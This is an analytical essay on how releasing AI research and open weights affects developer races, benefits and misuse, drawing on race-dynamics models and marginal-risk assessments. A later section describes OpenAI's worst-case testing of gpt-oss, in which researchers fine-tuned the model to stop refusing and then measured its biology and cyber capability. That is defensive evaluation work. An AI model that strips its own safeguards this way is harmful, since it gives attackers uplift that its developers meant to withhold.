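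Kimi k1.5 is better evidence of what would have happened without R1. Moonshot published this paper in the same week as R1, describing a similar approach that also used reinforcement learning without step-by-step scoring or tree search. This multiple discovery implies that the rediscovery delay for the core of the recipe, and so the maximum date shift for any one recipient, was only days. The practical delay was probably somewhat longer, since readers might have paid less attention to Moonshot's paper alone, which came without weights to test.

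The weights took longer to replace. The next open model that its developer described as comparable to R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, came out 44 days after R1. If Alibaba used nothing from DeepSeek, groups that needed an open reasoning model got one about six weeks sooner because of R1. The gain was larger, perhaps by months, if R1's paper or outputs helped Alibaba.

On this evidence, R1 mainly helped followers. In January 2025, a university group or small company could download a distilled model that solved more AIME problems than most commercial models from the previous summer, and could train its own model on R1's outputs. The disclosed information probably sped up the leading companies by a few weeks at most, and possibly not at all. That estimate excludes any changes they made because a Chinese competitor had nearly caught up with them.

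## How a release changes the race between developers

DeepSeek-R1 probably taught the leading American companies little about building reasoning models, but it showed them that a Chinese competitor was close behind. Developers who learn that a rival is close may spend more, test less or launch sooner, even if they copy nothing from the release. *Race dynamics* are the ways that fear of falling behind changes developers' speed, spending and care. Several groups of researchers have modeled these dynamics mathematically, but hardly anyone has measured them. The models are still useful because they show which facts about a race determine whether a release makes it more dangerous.

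### Five ways to affect a rival

| What the release does | How rivals may respond | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shows how close the developers are | Close rivals cut testing, while distant ones may relax or give up | Rivals' own estimates of the gap before and after, and changes to their test schedules |
| Raises the prize | Everyone spends more | Budgets revised within weeks, as Google's reportedly were after ChatGPT |
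| Brings in new entrants | More teams compete | New projects whose funding applications or code refer to the release |
| Lowers the value of a lead | Companies that sell models have less reason to train the next one | Price cuts, lost customers and cancelled training runs |
| Forces an earlier launch | A rival ships a finished model with less testing | A launch date that moved, with the old date on record |

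One release can do several of these things at once, and their effects on the race can be opposite. R1 added competitors by helping smaller developers build reasoning models. It also offered for free something close to what OpenAI was charging for, which made OpenAI's lead worth less. Annual spending figures would show only the net result. Internal documents are better for separating the effects, because a budget request might cite new demand, which suggests a bigger prize, or a rival's test scores, which suggest a narrower gap between developers.

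A release can lead a competitor to launch a model earlier without speeding up progress. Suppose a company has finished a model and planned ten weeks of safety tests, but launches after six because of a competitor's release. This cuts its testing time by 40%, but nobody has trained a better model any sooner. An analyst should count this as added risk, with almost no change in when better models arrive.

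### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones build on. In it, $n$ teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of precautions $s$ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

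Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 1$, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team takes the precautions that serve it best given what the others choose.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has a $1/n$ chance of winning. A team that lowers $s$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $es$ to it. Against that, it adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

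$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, its equilibrium level of precautions is $s = x/(en - e + 1)$. If all capabilities are public, the winner's level is $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the next team. In every case, $s$ is capped at 1. The table uses these formulas with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$.

| What the teams know | Winner's precautions, two teams | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
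|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | Half the winner's capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | The winner's lead, up to 1 | 42% | 67% |

Public knowledge of capabilities can make the outcome worse. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team takes precautions of 0.75 and runs a 25% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team knows it can overtake the leader by setting its precautions slightly more than 0.2 lower than the leader's. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own precautions to 0.2, so that its rival could not win even with no precautions. The leader then wins, but with an 80% risk of disaster.

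If the leader's capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 0.3, the leader still runs a 25% risk with private information, because it can't tell that its rival is weak. With public information, it can see that it would win even if it took every precaution.

Publicity makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer. When the leader's capability is 1 or less, the two effects cancel exactly on average. When it is above 1, the leader's caution can reach its maximum, so the safety gained in uneven races no longer offsets the risk added in close ones. This limit accounts for the whole difference between 33% and 42%.

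The ranking changes with the inputs. If $e$ and $\mu$ are both 0.5, the same formulas give two teams a 78% risk with private information and 67% with public information. The zero in the top row also depends on $\mu$, and becomes 50% at $\mu = 1$. Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was a fair description of AI in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies that run the same benchmarks on one another's models know far more, so the comparison between private and public information is the useful one for deciding whether to publish.

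The model also treats information only as knowledge about who is ahead, whereas a paper or a file of weights makes the follower more capable. If a release raised the weaker team's capability in the last example from 0.3 to 1.1, the lead would shrink from 1.2 to 0.4 and the risk would rise from zero to 60%. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, so a release that helped it catch up would remove that restraint.

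### When knowing the gap calms a race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They modelled two states, and if $k_i$ is a state's capability minus its precautions, its chance of winning is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

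Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The parameter $m$, *decisiveness*, sets how much a small lead matters. At $m = 0$ each developer is equally likely to win, and as $m$ grows without limit the formula approaches Armstrong's rule.

If two equally capable states both take full precautions, and each sees the other's success as no better than a disaster, each expects a value of 0.5, which is its chance of winning. If one state cut its precautions to 0.8, it would gain a lead of 0.2.

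| Decisiveness $m$ | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.2 | Expected value after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 77% | 0.61 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.79 |

At $m = 1$, even a completely selfish state would lose more than it gained from the cut. At $m = 6$, both states are tempted to make it.

This changes Armstrong's conclusion about information. Rivals who discover that they are close cut corners drastically if small leads decide the race, but have little reason to otherwise. Rivals who learn that they are far apart relax in either case. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with high enmity, public information was more dangerous only when $m$ was above about 6. That threshold depends on the inputs they chose, and nobody knows how to convert it into benchmark points or months.

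The paper illustrates the argument with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds by 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. Honest figures might have prevented much of that build-up. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, sped up the American effort because it was public proof of a close race, and the first American satellite followed four months later. These cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it. Both also involve the same two countries in the same years, so calling one race close and the other uneven is partly a matter of interpretation.

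The missile example suggests that publishing test results could help when competitors believe a rumour that a company is a year ahead, since modest but credible scores may calm them. The scores should come from an outside tester, because rivals have good reason to distrust a company that claims to be weak.

The decisiveness of the current AI race is a matter of judgement. Leading companies often match each other's products within months, which suggests that launching a product slightly earlier rarely has much effect on who wins. But a lead could matter far more if AI systems soon do most AI research, because the leader's systems would help it pull further ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a race nears its end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942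 the uncertainty had narrowed greatly, and the American government became far more willing to spend money and accept risks.

A release can make a race more decisive. OpenAI's charts for o1, like any good scaling law, gave competitors more confidence that extra effort would produce a better model. This possible downside is separate from the compute the finding saves.

### More competitors, and promises to slow down

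*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Armstrong's model also links more teams to more danger in the table above, where going from two teams to five raises every risk. But extra teams don't always raise the risk in Armstrong's model. With private information, low enmity and a wide spread of capability, they make it more likely that the winner is strong enough to be careful.

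Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though they expect to lose on average from achieving AGI. Dziuda, who teaches at the policy school UChicago Harris, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it lowers the risk on arrival when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. A published efficiency gain resembles extra resources, since every firm can do more with the same chips. If the analogy holds, publishing the same gain could make a race between three companies safer and a race between ten more dangerous. The paper that presents the model doesn't apply it to publication or measure the real number of firms at which the effect on risk reverses.

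In their model, if one firm credibly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But in Gan's model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a lab's rivals slow down only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that real competition is that strong.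 Gan also calculates that a lab that halves the share of compute it spends on research would take about 22 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps growing, and this result depends less on those choices.

Secrecy can also make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that face a shared risk of disaster. According to Gan, they find that a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. A firm can't respond to a broken promise it doesn't know about. So even in a highly decisive race, where Armstrong's argument favours secrecy, companies trying to keep an agreement may need to disclose more. They could show their results to an inspector without publishing them.

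A leader can also trade information for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, compare this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries with nuclear weapons share civilian technology with countries that agree not to seek them. In their model, when the prize is large, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between competitors is neither too large nor too small. A leader that has already published everything has no information left to trade. Companies could also reduce the prize by promising in advance to share enormous profits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which extends Armstrong's model, firms make this promise and still want to keep it after they learn how strong their competitors are.

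### Do open models reduce racing?

The argument that open models calm the race starts from profit. jessicata (2024), in *how do open ai models affect incentive to race*, a post on LessWrong, supposes that customers can use the best open model free of charge. Let $f(x)$ be what a customer would pay per day for a model that cost $x$ to train. If the open model cost $x$ and a company's closed model cost $y$, the company can charge only for the difference, $f(y) - f(x)$. The value of upgrading to a more expensive model $z$ is then

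$$\text{gain per customer per day} = f(z) - \max\bigl(f(x),\ f(y)\bigr)$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the open model is worth $2 a day to each customer, the company's current model $5 and its planned model $7, and that the company can charge only the difference between its model's value and the open model's. The upgrade would raise its daily income per customer by $2, from $3 to $5. If the open model improves to $4, income falls, but the upgrade still adds $2. If the open model reaches $6, the company earns nothing from its current model and would earn $1 from the new one, so the upgrade adds only $1. A better open model therefore either lowers the incentive to train the next closed model or leaves it unchanged.

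This result assumes identical customers and a single company selling closed models. jessicata argued that competition between companies would usually further reduce their incentive to train. The result depends most on the assumption that the open model doesn't make a closed model cheaper to build, but DeepSeek's weights and R1's outputs did make building one cheaper for other developers. If an upgrade costs the equivalent of $1.50 per customer per day, the company drops it when the gain falls from $2 to $1. If the open release also cuts the cost to $0.80, the upgrade becomes profitable again.

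Other people on LessWrong raised several more objections:

- A government that had given up on catching the leaders might start spending heavily once an open model brought its researchers close to the frontier, and it would care much less about lost profits.
- A developer that wants the prestige of having the best open model may release its next one sooner when a competitor overtakes it.
- Company founders tend to be overconfident, so falling profits would take a long time to discourage them, and meanwhile they would hurry to stay ahead of the open models.

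The last objection fits the $6 case well. The upgrade adds only $1, but the company loses all its income if it does nothing, and managers may react more to the threat of that loss than to the small gain.

Gan's model contains an extreme version of jessicata's argument. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. The labs would then slow down to the pace of the common rule. Gan says real releases fall short of this because they come late, labs withhold some research, and foreign rivals can read them too. A company that publishes while others keep their secrets is therefore in a very different position from a company in an industry where everyone publishes.

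Developers can also release models as a way to compete. In Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel's *Why Open Source?* (2026), developers care about their position relative to the best competitor. Publishing brings a developer outside improvements and easier recruitment, but it also helps its competitors. If everyone else is closed, a developer gains by opening its model when that benefit exceeds the boost to its strongest rival. This condition is easier to meet for a developer far behind the leaders, because they have little to learn from its model. A follower's open release is therefore poor evidence that it has stopped competing, and a leader can't assume that its own release would improve its position in the same way.

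### What developers have done

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it before ChatGPT came out. Its defenders say it gave up investment and publicity it could easily have had. Critics doubt that the decision slowed anyone down, because OpenAI employees may have known what Claude could do. One critic guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. No public document supports this, and Brockman gives a different reason in his account of the launch. Even so, demonstrating a system to a few people can be enough to show a competitor that it can be built.

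Even without a leak, Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back could have delayed the public surge of interest by at most the time between when Claude was ready and when ChatGPT launched. A fair estimate of the decision's effect should also consider what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic had released first. OpenAI might have launched GPT-4 sooner, with less testing.

Launch dates often look like responses to rivals, but a shared date doesn't show which company changed its schedule, or by how much. Anthropic, for example, opened Claude to customers on the day OpenAI released GPT-4. The evidence is better when a company changes its plans and gives the reason, as OpenAI did in December 2025. Altman declared an internal "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from other planned products.

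The evidence that competition reduces safety work is also thin. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. It also argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident, because customers want reliable products. Customers are less likely to reward protection against a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that researchers have to establish the effects of competition separately in each setting. AI Impacts questions whether AI is an arms race at all, since going faster may not serve even a selfish developer. People who believe they are in a race may still behave as if they were.

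In September 2026 some of the companies' leaders called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

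On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, even requiring every lab to use a quarter of its compute for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%.

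This sequence is roughly what the race models predict. Companies first agreed to inspections, which slow them down only a little, and left open the harder question of whether to slow down together. Anthropic's unilateral promise was also about evaluators, so it doesn't test the Chicago prediction that competitors will slow down when one firm does. The evaluators could still help later, because companies are more likely to accept a limit on speed if someone can check that their rivals comply.

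### What to check before publishing

A developer considering a release should first find out what its competitors already believe. If they have already run the model, publishing its scores changes little. Credible scores may calm competitors who overestimate the developer's lead, but they may also lead competitors who are close, but think they are far behind, to push hard to catch up. Recent hires from other companies, investors and outside forecasters can help the developer estimate these beliefs, though confidentiality agreements limit what former employees may say.

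The developer should then ask whether the release would narrow the gap as well as reveal it. Publishing a capability score may discourage a distant rival, while publishing a training method may help it compete again. The developer should also name the groups that would enter the race if they had this one item, and check whether they have the chips and staff to use it.

The timing of a release matters most when a rival has finished a model but not yet released it. A developer can't always know this, but can often find hints in public hiring, customer previews and leaked product names. Delaying an announcement by a few weeks may give a competitor time to complete its tests, with very little downside for anyone. Agreeing on launch dates with a rival would raise competition-law problems, so the developer would need legal advice before discussing them.

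No one has measured enmity or decisiveness for AI companies, and outsiders rarely see how much testing a company planned before it changed its schedule. The models' percentages therefore cannot be used as forecasts. An analyst can still give a rough range, such as a 5% to 30% chance that one rival launches two to six weeks early, and state that it is a personal judgement.

Developers could improve on such guesses with little effort. Before a major release, a developer could ask several independent forecasters when each competitor will launch its next model and how long the competitor will spend testing that model. The developer could repeat the questions a week after the release, and later compare both sets of answers with what happened. Other news from that week would also affect the forecasts, but doing this for a dozen releases would give researchers a much better record than the launch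 dates and recollections they have now.

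## Estimating the benefits of publication and the misuse it adds

A release also affects people outside the race between developers. Researchers, companies and ordinary users can use what is released, and so can people who want to cause harm. The benefits and the misuse, like the effect on rivals, depend on what would have happened without the release.

### What the benefits are and how to measure them

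| Benefit | What to measure | How much structured access would also provide |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Studies that needed the weights or method, and how long they would otherwise have waited | Tests of behaviour and some fine-tuning, but little work on the model's internals unless the developer builds tools for it |
| Independent checks | Claims that outsiders confirmed or corrected | Most tests of behaviour, if the developer keeps the same version available |
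| Follow-on science | Research on the topics the release affected, compared with similar topics it did not | Nearly everything, if scientists mainly need the model's outputs |
| Cheaper or wider use | Money saved at the same quality, and people who could not use such a model before | Low prices if the developer chooses them, but no offline use and no use on data that must stay on the premises |

Weights matter most for research on what happens inside a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sorts research by the access it requires. Text from a closed model allows only limited and noisy evaluation. With open weights, researchers can see every internal state, which is enough for many interpretability questions. To learn how the training text shaped a behaviour, they often need that text or copies of the model saved during training, and few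 developers publish those.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives two more reasons why researchers want weights. Companies regularly retire closed models, and then nobody can repeat experiments on them. Safety filters also block some legitimate work, such as simulating how people behave online, including the toxic comments they write. A developer could fix both problems without releasing weights by keeping old versions running and giving vetted researchers access to an unfiltered version.

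*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that open weights at current levels of capability reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because they support safety research outside the companies and make more people aware of what AI can do. The post also says that open weights help outside researchers advance general capabilities, which its author thinks is probably bad on balance. The author admits that the overall judgement depends on quantities that are hard to estimate.

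Outsiders may need much less than a model's weights to check its developer's claims. For example, they found the error in the Chinchilla constants using a published chart. But the weights aren't always enough. A high benchmark score may mean that the questions were in the training data, and only information about that data can show whether they were.

### Follow-on science after AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 provides some of the best measurements of follow-on science. In July 2021 DeepMind put predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins into a free database. Laboratories had already worked out the structures of about 8% of the proteins in a standard catalogue, so the database was most informative about the other 92%. Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, summarised in NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), compares research on the two groups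 before and after the release.

Excluding papers about structure itself, publications on the previously unsolved proteins rose 16% to 25% relative to those on solved proteins, and more than 35% by 2024. Early drug experiments on the unsolved proteins did not increase significantly. An increase may come later, since companies usually want evidence that a protein matters in a disease before they look for a drug.

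A relative increase can overstate the total gain. Suppose scientists publish 100 papers a year on solved proteins and 100 on unsolved ones, and then switch 10 papers from solved to unsolved proteins. There are now 110 papers on unsolved proteins and 90 on solved ones, a relative increase of 22%, but the total is still 200.

Studies of laboratory work on protein structures have the same difficulty. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that laboratories' submissions of structures to the public archive rose by 41% for proteins with full and usable predictions. Hill and Stein found that the overall rate of such work hardly changed. These results can both be right if laboratories moved their effort from some proteins to others, and Mohnen and Gans conclude that work shifted towards proteins closer to existing knowledge. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) reports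 that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher. This is an association, and it may partly reflect productive laboratories adopting the tool first. Google DeepMind supported the study.

Most of the measured benefit came from the predictions. DeepMind could have delivered much of it through the database without publishing the code or weights, though scientists studying a protein missing from the database would have needed some way to run the model.

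### What cheaper models are worth

Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes an attempt by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue to estimate what open models are worth. They studied OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models, from May to September 2025. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with 23 cents for open ones. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed models on benchmarks at release and usually caught up within 13 weeks, yet closed models handled nearly 80% of the tokens.

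Nagle and Yue calculated that customers could cut their spending by over 70% by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better. In a world market of about $35 billion, that would save them roughly $25 billion a year. The estimate leaves out the cost of switching and relies on data from OpenRouter, which handles only about 1% of world spending. Much of the saving would also be revenue lost by sellers, so the gain to society is smaller. That gain comes mainly from lower running costs and from use by people who could not otherwise afford a model.

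Customers have since moved towards open models. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models from the four leading American laboratories had 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026, though their total use was still growing.

Whether a cheaper model is good enough depends on the task. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 26 models on cyber-defence work. With a limit of 300 messages, the open-weight model GLM-5.3-flash scored highest, and its run cost $2. With a limit of 70, another open-weight model led the best closed one by 0.010, well within the margin of error. In a test on cancer treatment decisions, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.5% higher than the open-weight GLM-5.1. The whole test cost $20.68 with Claude and $3.73 with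 GLM-5.1, so a hospital would probably care much more about the score than the fee, unless it could not send patient records to an outside company.

Price lists also miss some costs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that users of open weights pay for computing, engineering and checking instead of API fees. A cheap model that raises many false alarms can cost more overall, so a fair comparison uses the total cost of reaching a given quality.

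To value a single release, an analyst has to subtract what the next one would have provided. For example, if an open model saved its users $1 billion a year compared with the best existing open model, and an equally good one appeared six weeks later, the first release would be worth about $115 million in savings, even if people used it for years. Published studies rarely make this subtraction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that research on the economic impact of advanced open-weight models is still limited, and infers their value from studies of open science and open-source software.

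### Whether knowledge helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing a dangerous result can help some people misuse it and help others stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine which effect is larger.

Publication helps attackers little if they would soon have made the discovery themselves or learned it from one another. It also helps little if they can't understand the work, or lack the money, equipment or other knowledge needed to apply it. It most helps attackers who are capable enough to use the result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe say these attackers are in the "Goldilocks zone". Who is in that zone depends on whether the developer publishes an insight, code or weights.

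Defenders, too, benefit only if they did not already have the knowledge and can use it. The benefit then depends on how many more people start working on a defence, whether an effective one is possible, and how easily it can spread. The owner of a website can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building.

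Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately ignore the chance that somebody else will soon publish the same result. They want researchers to choose a policy as if the whole field would follow it. If ten groups each publish because the other nine will, each is right that its own paper makes little difference, but the ten papers together may do a lot of harm. Estimating what one release changes still requires accounting for how soon others would rediscover the result, but a developer setting a general policy also has to consider the combined effect.

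The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out benefits such as economic growth. A release that helps attackers more than defenders may therefore still be worthwhile.

### Why software flaws are a poor guide

Much of the argument over GPT-2 used ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. One of the Brown University students who copied the model objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

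Disclosing a flaw usually works well in software. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw without help, so keeping it secret protects users less.

AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are much harder to change than software. In 2019 criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. A detector might catch such calls, but a company would have to monitor its staff's conversations and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to select the fakes that get past it. *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, the paper that introduced the Grover model, found that articles selected this way were harder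 to detect until the detector had been trained on many of them.

In some cases, the defenders are large technology companies, which could probably have made the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from examples and did not count cases, so they can't say how large that fraction is.

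Some AI research does resemble the disclosure of a software vulnerability. A model that finds flaws in code can help developers patch them, so the outcome depends on who gets the model first and how fast defenders can fix those flaws.

### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond the risk from existing tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts had reached a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way. Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps and apply them to sexual images of real people, made or altered without their consent.

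| Step | Finding for fake intimate images, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups make such images of people they know and of public figures |
| Existing risk | Photo editors and face-swapping tools came first. People had used one Telegram bot to make over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Social media sites can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removal across sites |
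| Added risk | Considerable. Open image models let people with little skill depict a specific person, and known cases have caused clear harm |
| Ease of new defence | Difficult. The models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can recall them, but sites can remove versions made for this purpose |
| Assumptions | Existing models will stay in use, and some sharing will move to private channels |

Kapoor and colleagues reached a different answer when they applied the same steps to automated searches for software flaws. They rated the added risk as low because attackers already had good tools, defenders could also use open models, and the researchers knew of no successful use of open models for this purpose. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That judgement is over two years old and should not be applied to current models.

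Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed at least one step. Those six studies therefore did not show an added risk, though one may have existed.

Analysts can put numbers on the steps if they have enough data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate the risk without language models, then estimates how much the models add. In an invented example, criminals attempt a type of fraud 200 times a year and succeed 5% of the time, which gives 10 successes. A release raises the attempts to 220 and the success rate to 6%, which gives 13.2 successes, so the release adds 3.2 a year.

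An analyst should credit a release only with the defences it caused. Suppose a new defence then stops a quarter of the successful frauds, leaving 9.9. If defenders built it only because of the release, the release has slightly reduced fraud. If they would have built it anyway, fraud without the release would have fallen to 7.5, so the release still adds 2.4.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the result as an absolute number, as here, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. For most AI risks, the data for such a calculation are missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are, so developers mostly compare models' test scores instead.

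### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a language model with open weights. Before that, developers had commonly reported how often an open model refused dangerous requests. This shows little about the model's risk, because users can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss.

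OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. For biology, "High" means the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

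Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained private versions of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in each field. They compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, and in biology also with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

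On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one, where it was a point ahead. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. In cybersecurity it did not beat o3 on any test, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI released gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

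The comparison has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do and made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous. But the biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, which was not available to the public. OpenAI treated it as an upper limit on what people could get from o3 by evading its safeguards. Compared with what attackers could really get, gpt-oss may have added more.

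Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and some results had margins of error several points wide. Better tools could later get more capability from the same weights, which OpenAI can no longer withdraw. The study is still much stronger evidence than a refusal rate, because it measured the model an attacker would use.

### Later assessments

Testing open models after deliberately altering them has become standard advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of open weights has to cover malicious fine-tuning. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also recommend this, along with a comparison with existing tools. They would require the most intensive tests and an outside audit for open models that surpass the best closed models, and lighter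 checks for open models that are well behind.

Tse and colleagues would also treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the open model's developer can't monitor or block users. How much lower depends partly on how well society can defend itself at the time. The framework gives no numbers for this adjustment, so two assessors could follow it and disagree about the same model.

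The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models and has an obvious interest in open release. Z.AI did slow its release of GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start, which is valuable if they can find and fix flaws before everyone has the model, but it does nothing to reduce misuse after the weights are out.

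### When every small step passes

Marginal risk depends on what people can already do, and every release changes that. If each release raises the risk by a fraction $m$ over the models already available, then after $n$ releases

$$R_n = R_0 (1 + m)^n$$

where $R_0$ is the original risk. With an invented increase of 5% each time, ten releases raise the risk by 63%, although none of them added more than 5% to the risk just before it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this as a "boiling frog" effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope for a developer to compare each open release only with its previous one. Wallace and colleagues share the concern. They caution that a series of open releases could gradually reach high or critical capability without any clear jump.

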